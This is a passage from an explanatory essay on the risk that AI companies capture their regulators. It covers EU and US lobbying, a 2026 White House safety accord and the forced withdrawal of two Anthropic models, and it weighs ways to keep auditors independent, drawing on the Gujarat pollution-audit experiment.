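The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one that November. The European Parliament and national governments agreed to a delay in 2026.

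Under the Commission's proposal, the requirements for most high-risk systems could take effect as late as December 2027, 16 months after the original date. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices could take effect as late as August 2028.

A public request, a refusal and then a reversal within five months look very much like successful lobbying. Companies also had far more access to officials than anyone else. According to Wei and colleagues, 77 percent of the meetings on AI senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with the industry. Mistral had a well-connected advocate in Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister who became its adviser and shareholder. He had argued for looser rules on models like Mistral's while the EU was negotiating the law.

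But politicians also asked for more time. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, did the same in September. The US government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply were also running late, and even a regulator with no sympathy for industry might hesitate to enforce requirements before anyone had explained how to meet them.

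Birhane and colleagues say the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the law. That seems too strong. The companies had also asked to postpone the rules for general-purpose AI models, which matter most to developers such as OpenAI and Google, and those rules took effect on schedule in August 2025. The late standards gave the Commission its own reason to delay the high-risk rules, but it may still have acted because of the lobbying. Internal drafts from the months between the refusal and the proposal might show which mattered more.

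### Lobbyists and election money in the United States

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the U.S. federal government on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Many worked for several clients, so there were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, and 82 percent of these involved a company or a corporate trade group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

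These figures include anyone who mentioned the subject once in a year's disclosures, and most of the clients were outside the software industry. A hospital group that wants Medicare to pay for diagnostic software is counted along with OpenAI. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had passed no broad AI law, but it fails to pass laws on many subjects, and the number of lobbyists doesn't show what it would have done without them.

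Spending on elections has grown too. Leading the Future, a network that wants a federal law to override state AI rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry has therefore funded both sides, though much more of its money goes to opposing state regulation. Political spending doesn't always succeed, as the industry's defeats in local votes on data centres showed.

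### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

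The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes. By December 31, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an outside auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

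By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the deadline of December 31 by signing a contract that day with an auditor that reports a year later, or after the model has gone on sale.

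The accord also commits some of the companies to little that they were not already doing. OpenAI already had a safety committee of directors and had let in outside evaluators the previous month. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suggested that large companies like rules that match their existing practice, because such rules put no burden on them but bind their competitors. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, so it does not bind their other competitors.

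People from the industry also helped oversee the accord. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. His move is a clear example of the revolving door, and his former firm has a large financial interest in how the government treats AI. His background doesn't show that he weakened the accord, and it isn't publicly known who proposed leaving out penalties.

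Whether the accord harms the public depends on what would have existed without it. If the alternative was no federal oversight, even a weak audit is an improvement. But the accord would replace binding rules with promises if it helps the administration override stricter state laws, which Trump had already tried to restrict by executive order in December 2025. The accord could also become the first draft of a law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the framework binding.

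### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The same administration has also kept AI products off the market. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most powerful models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the voluntary framework has in practice become a licensing system.

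The withdrawal probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. The company's revenue averaged about $120 million a day over the first nine months of 2026. If the two models brought in a quarter of that, a share invented here for illustration, 19 days without them would have cost nearly $600 million. No ethics committee described so far is known to have imposed such a loss on an AI company, and a fully captured government would not have imposed one either.

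The industry may still have captured some parts of AI policy and not others. Officials who worry about national security may act quickly when they think a model could help a foreign government, yet show no interest in what chatbots do to teenagers. The order might also have helped Anthropic's competitors, who could sell to its customers while its best models were unavailable. Critics have reason to suspect a grudge as well, because Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year over military uses of its models. The limits on OpenAI's release count against both suspicions, though a request to limit a launch is much milder than an order to withdraw a product.

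How the government uses this power may make capture easier in future. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. When the FDA refuses a drug, the company at least knows what the law required it to prove. An AI company that does not know the standard has more reason to seek favor with the officials who apply it, by hiring their former colleagues or supporting their political allies. If those officials later allow the release of a dangerous model, outsiders will have no published standard to judge the decision by.

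## Ways to protect overseers from the firms they review, and how they have been tested

A published standard makes it harder to trade favours for approvals, but the people who apply it may still depend on the company for fees, information or a future job. Reformers have proposed ways to remove each kind of dependence, and governments already use many of them, but few have been properly tested. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that economists ran on auditors who measure factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

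### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Under the usual arrangement, a factory hired and paid an auditing firm, which visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules included safeguards. For example, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

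The safeguards did not work well. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one could cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

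The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules there for two years, starting in 2009:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
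3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also checked some factories that were still under the old rules. At these factories, 29 percent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed pollution within the legal limit, often only just within it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 percent of plants were breaking the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but ordinary audits found only 7 percent of plants doing so.

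The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the comparison factories, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 percent fall. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison factories, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most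 extreme readings are capped.

The dirtiest factories were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the pollution limit. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, almost 10 percent of the plants had lost their water or electricity for some time in the year before the study. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

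The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think they work best together. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them. Checks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution jumped just as the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time.

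The package cost about $1,300 per factory. The researchers tentatively valued its benefits at $7,300 but warned that this relied on strong assumptions. The regulator's leaders approved similar rules in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor factories can choose them. The evidence for the package still comes from a two-year trial, and the researchers warned that the people doing the checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

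### What would differ for AI

Gujarat had 42 auditing firms to draw on in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and many of their staff could get jobs at the companies that build those models. Random assignment does little to make evaluators independent if there are only three of them and all hope to work for the same five developers. Random assignment can also waste expertise, since an evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work. For financial audits, which have the same problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments that last longer than a year.

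Checking an evaluator's work would be harder too. A second laboratory can measure the same waste water with the same equipment, and a second evaluator can run the same test on the same model, but much of an AI safety report is a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, their safest course would be to repeat what most people in the field already believed, and an evaluator who reported a new danger would lose money.

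Another difference is that an auditor in Gujarat takes a sample from a pipe or chimney, whereas an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased model. The evaluator also needs a regulator that will act on a bad report, as Gujarat's did.

A government could still adapt this package for AI, for example by licensing a small panel of evaluators, assigning one to each developer for three years, paying the evaluators from a common fund and having a rival repeat some of the tests without warning. Developers could no longer dismiss an incompetent evaluator, so they would need someone to hear their complaints. This combination has not been tested for AI.

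### Paying overseers from a common fund

Anthropic has suggested government money or "pooled funding" for evaluators, so that they don't depend on any one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the company's policy framework in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill.

The closest American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had failed to stop an accounting fraud. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies, based mainly on their market value, and a company cannot withhold its share even if it dislikes the board's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves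 the board's budget.

The act changed who pays the overseer of auditors, but listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Research on credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays an auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This was not an experiment, so other differences between the agencies could have contributed.

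A levy protects an overseer from one angry company better than from a whole industry. Thousands of listed companies pay for the accounting board, and few of them would notice if it became stricter. If five AI developers paid nearly all of a levy, they could easily lobby together to cut it. A formula set in law would at least spare the overseer from negotiating its funding with them every few years, as the FDA negotiates its user fees with industry. But legislators can change a formula, just as they can cut funding from general taxation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish the accounting board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the provision did not become law.

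### Later jobs, conflicts and terms of office

Many governments impose a cooling-off period, which bars officials from working for the industry for some time after they leave office. The best argument for it is that a delay makes it harder for a company to reward a recent favour. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) reports evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. This is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't test whether cooling-off periods reduce it.

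Banning officials from joining AI companies after they leave government makes recruitment harder. If an engineer could earn $900,000 a year at an AI company and $300,000 elsewhere (both figures are invented), a two-year ban would mean losing $1.2 million, on top of accepting a lower salary in government. An agency could pay people during the ban or limit it to matters they had handled. US law already stops former officials from representing a company on a specific matter they worked on, but it still allows them to advise the company "behind the scenes", as the FDA told departing staff they could.

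The accounting board's experience shows that secure funding does not solve this problem. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people who had worked there and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board's inspectors planned to examine. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Wei and colleagues suggest making government careers more attractive, with better pay and training, so that fewer people want to leave. Higher pay may also make officials harder to bribe, but a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Wei and colleagues also report that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest in AI less rigorously than in older industries because they don't know the companies or the jobs. Training their staff about both would be cheap.

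Recusal is less restrictive than a ban because a person with a conflict of interest sits out only the decisions it affects. The research on FDA advisers' votes supports a rule limited to ties with the company under review. A broader rule could leave an AI committee with hardly anyone who understands the subject.

Fixed terms protect officials, like members of a company's ethics board, from dismissal over an unwelcome decision, but only if the law prevents early removal. They also make it harder to remove someone who is bad at the job. Renewable terms give officials a reason to please whoever reappoints them. Non-renewable terms remove that reason, but officials then know when they will have to look for work, and von Knebel's evidence suggests that the last year is the risky one. A non-renewable term therefore works better with a cooling-off period.

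Cultural capture is harder to prevent, and many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures could do little about it. Recruiting officials from varied backgrounds and warning them about cultural capture might help. Some agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't get too close to one company, but inspectors new to a factory take longer to understand it.

### Information the company does not control

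An overseer that can run its own tests relies less on what a company chooses to reveal. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops technical standards, along with public computing for AI research. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a consortium called CalCompute to explore public computing, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Britain already has a public laboratory, the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models but relies largely on companies for access.

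Public laboratories are expensive, and they compete with AI companies for staff. Borrowing people from industry is cheaper. Von Knebel notes that Britain, Singapore and Canada run such exchanges, but the borrowed staff take their knowledge with them when they leave, and they may be reluctant to offend an employer they will soon rejoin.

Legal rights of access let overseers examine a company without its permission. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so their effects are not yet clear. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that would make the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The state's attorney general could read the full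 audit reports, and the public would get summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

California's SB 53 is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier draft also required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following the plan, but legislators removed that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that California AI bills had repeatedly included outside audits, but that no such requirement had become law by July 2026. Industry groups had argued that the state had no agreed standards for AI audits and no system for disciplining bad auditors.

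Each outsider who can examine an unreleased model is another person who could leak it. A full audit could also delay the model's release.

Making regulators publish their reasons is a much cheaper reform. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table with each final rule that lists the comments they received and explains why they accepted or rejected each one. The table can supply some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test requires, though it can't prevent capture. If a rule copies text from a company's comment, anyone can see that and read the regulator's explanation. The main expense is staff time, which could be considerable for a proposal that attracts thousands of comments. The table also leaves out whatever the company said in private. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly.

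Employees are often the only people who know what a company has not told its overseers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports they receive. But the protection against retaliation covers only staff who assess or manage the most serious risks, and only for reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who took the same worry to an outside evaluator, as safety staff sometimes do, would apparently not be covered.

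The law also offers whistleblowers no reward. The False Claims Act, an older US law, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money, and it has led to many cases against defence contractors. Rewards bring out more information, but they also attract weak claims that somebody has to investigate. A company that fears disclosure may also tell fewer employees about problems.

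### Giving outside groups a right to act

A regulator and a company can keep a deal secret if nobody else sees the regulator's records. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) proposed giving a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union, three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and to take the company to court if the regulator won't.

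Suppose a company can save $10 million by leaving a fault unrepaired, and an official will overlook the fault in return for favours worth $2 million (all figures here are invented). The company gains $8 million. Now suppose a union also receives the inspection report and can sue. If the union has a 70 percent chance of forcing the company to make the $10 million repair and pay a $10 million penalty, the company's expected loss from a lawsuit is $14 million. The deal with the official would then leave the company $6 million worse off than repairing the fault at the start, so it makes the repair.

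The company could try to buy off the union's leader as well. If that took another $2 million, the deal would be profitable again. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would have groups compete for the seat, make their leaders face elections, and let ordinary members read the file too. If five groups could each expose the deal and each wanted $2 million to stay silent, the company would lose $2 million by making it.

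Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to stop corrupt deals without destroying useful cooperation. They used an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory and its regulator trust each other and the factory spends $2 million to remove 100 tons of pollution. If each expects the other to cheat, the regulator enforces the rules strictly, and the factory spends $3 million to remove 75 tons. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes corruption harder but also hinders that trust. Having a third party watch them allows the same inspector to keep dealing with the same company.

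They called their case "purely theoretical", although most Australian states had recently adopted a similar arrangement for workplace safety. Elected union representatives there could accompany inspectors, read their reports and challenge a decision not to act. Workers know their workplace well and have an obvious interest in its safety, whereas a chatbot's users are scattered across the world and may never learn that it has harmed them.

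Critics doubt that the idea would work widely. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many ways interest groups can influence regulation. An environmental group needs donations and publicity, so it may prefer a dramatic lawsuit to a sensible repair. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that collaboration of this kind needs, at a minimum, local issues and groups willing to cooperate, neither of which describes the politics of AI very well.

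There is some evidence on a milder version, in which US agencies negotiate a new rule with companies and campaigners before proposing it. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein found that business, environmental and government participants all rated these negotiations more favourably than participants in ordinary rule-making rated theirs. This is encouraging about cooperation but is weak evidence about capture, since participants can like a deal that harms someone who wasn't there.

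Including outsiders in oversight may achieve little if they are few or lack money. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, von Knebel notes, and the group dropped its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Some governments pay for outsiders to take part. Canada's energy regulator funds non-industry groups that want to appear at its hearings. A 1975 US law allowed the Federal Trade Commission to pay the costs of groups whose views would otherwise go unheard, according to the Cato Institute's *Warring Critiques of Regulation*. But the official who hands out the money can favour friendly groups, and each new participant slows the process. For AI, giving outsiders full access to the regulator's files would also expose details of dangerous capabilities and security flaws to many more people.

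### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers would rather have expert private firms do the checking under a government licence. The government would set the required results, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the firms would work out how to test for them. Supporters say these firms could pay better salaries than a government agency and update their tests faster.

California began building such a system in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Under the July version of SB 813, a new commission would write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a tougher one for best practice. Auditors with proven expertise could qualify as "independent verification organizations"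 and assess systems against the tougher standard. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general or revoke a verifier's licence.

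The main objection is that verifiers who compete for clients may compete on leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did and as commercial IRBs have a reason to do. The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer is worth $4 million a year in profit to a verifier and will probably stay for five years unless the verifier fails its model. An honest failing report then costs the verifier $20 million. If being caught in a false report would cost it a licence worth $60 million, honesty is the more profitable choice only when the chance of being caught is above one in three. Gujarat's rate of checking, one reading in five, would be too low. If the government assigned the verifier and the developer could not switch, the verifier would lose no money by reporting honestly.

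Reputation may counter the pressure to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even in Gujarat. A developer that wants to impress hospitals or insurers might likewise choose a strict verifier. This only works if customers can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, which is hard when the failures they fear are rare. Before 2008, a few large, long-established credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bonds that later failed, despite their reputations.

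The reward for certification also affects whether companies seek lenient verifiers. SB 813 originally gave companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That would have given companies a strong reason to pay for a lenient verifier. The July 2026 version contained no such immunity, so companies have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to seek a voluntary certificate at all.

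Both bills would let the developer choose its verifier, as the White House accord does with auditors. Assigning verifiers would remove the reward for leniency, but also the reward for working better or faster than a rival. Britain already accepts a similar loss of choice in its ethics review of medical research. The July version of SB 813 allowed the commission to run voluntary pilot programmes, so California could test both approaches. It could let half of the participating companies choose their verifier, assign verifiers to the rest at random, and have a second team repeat some of the tests for both groups.
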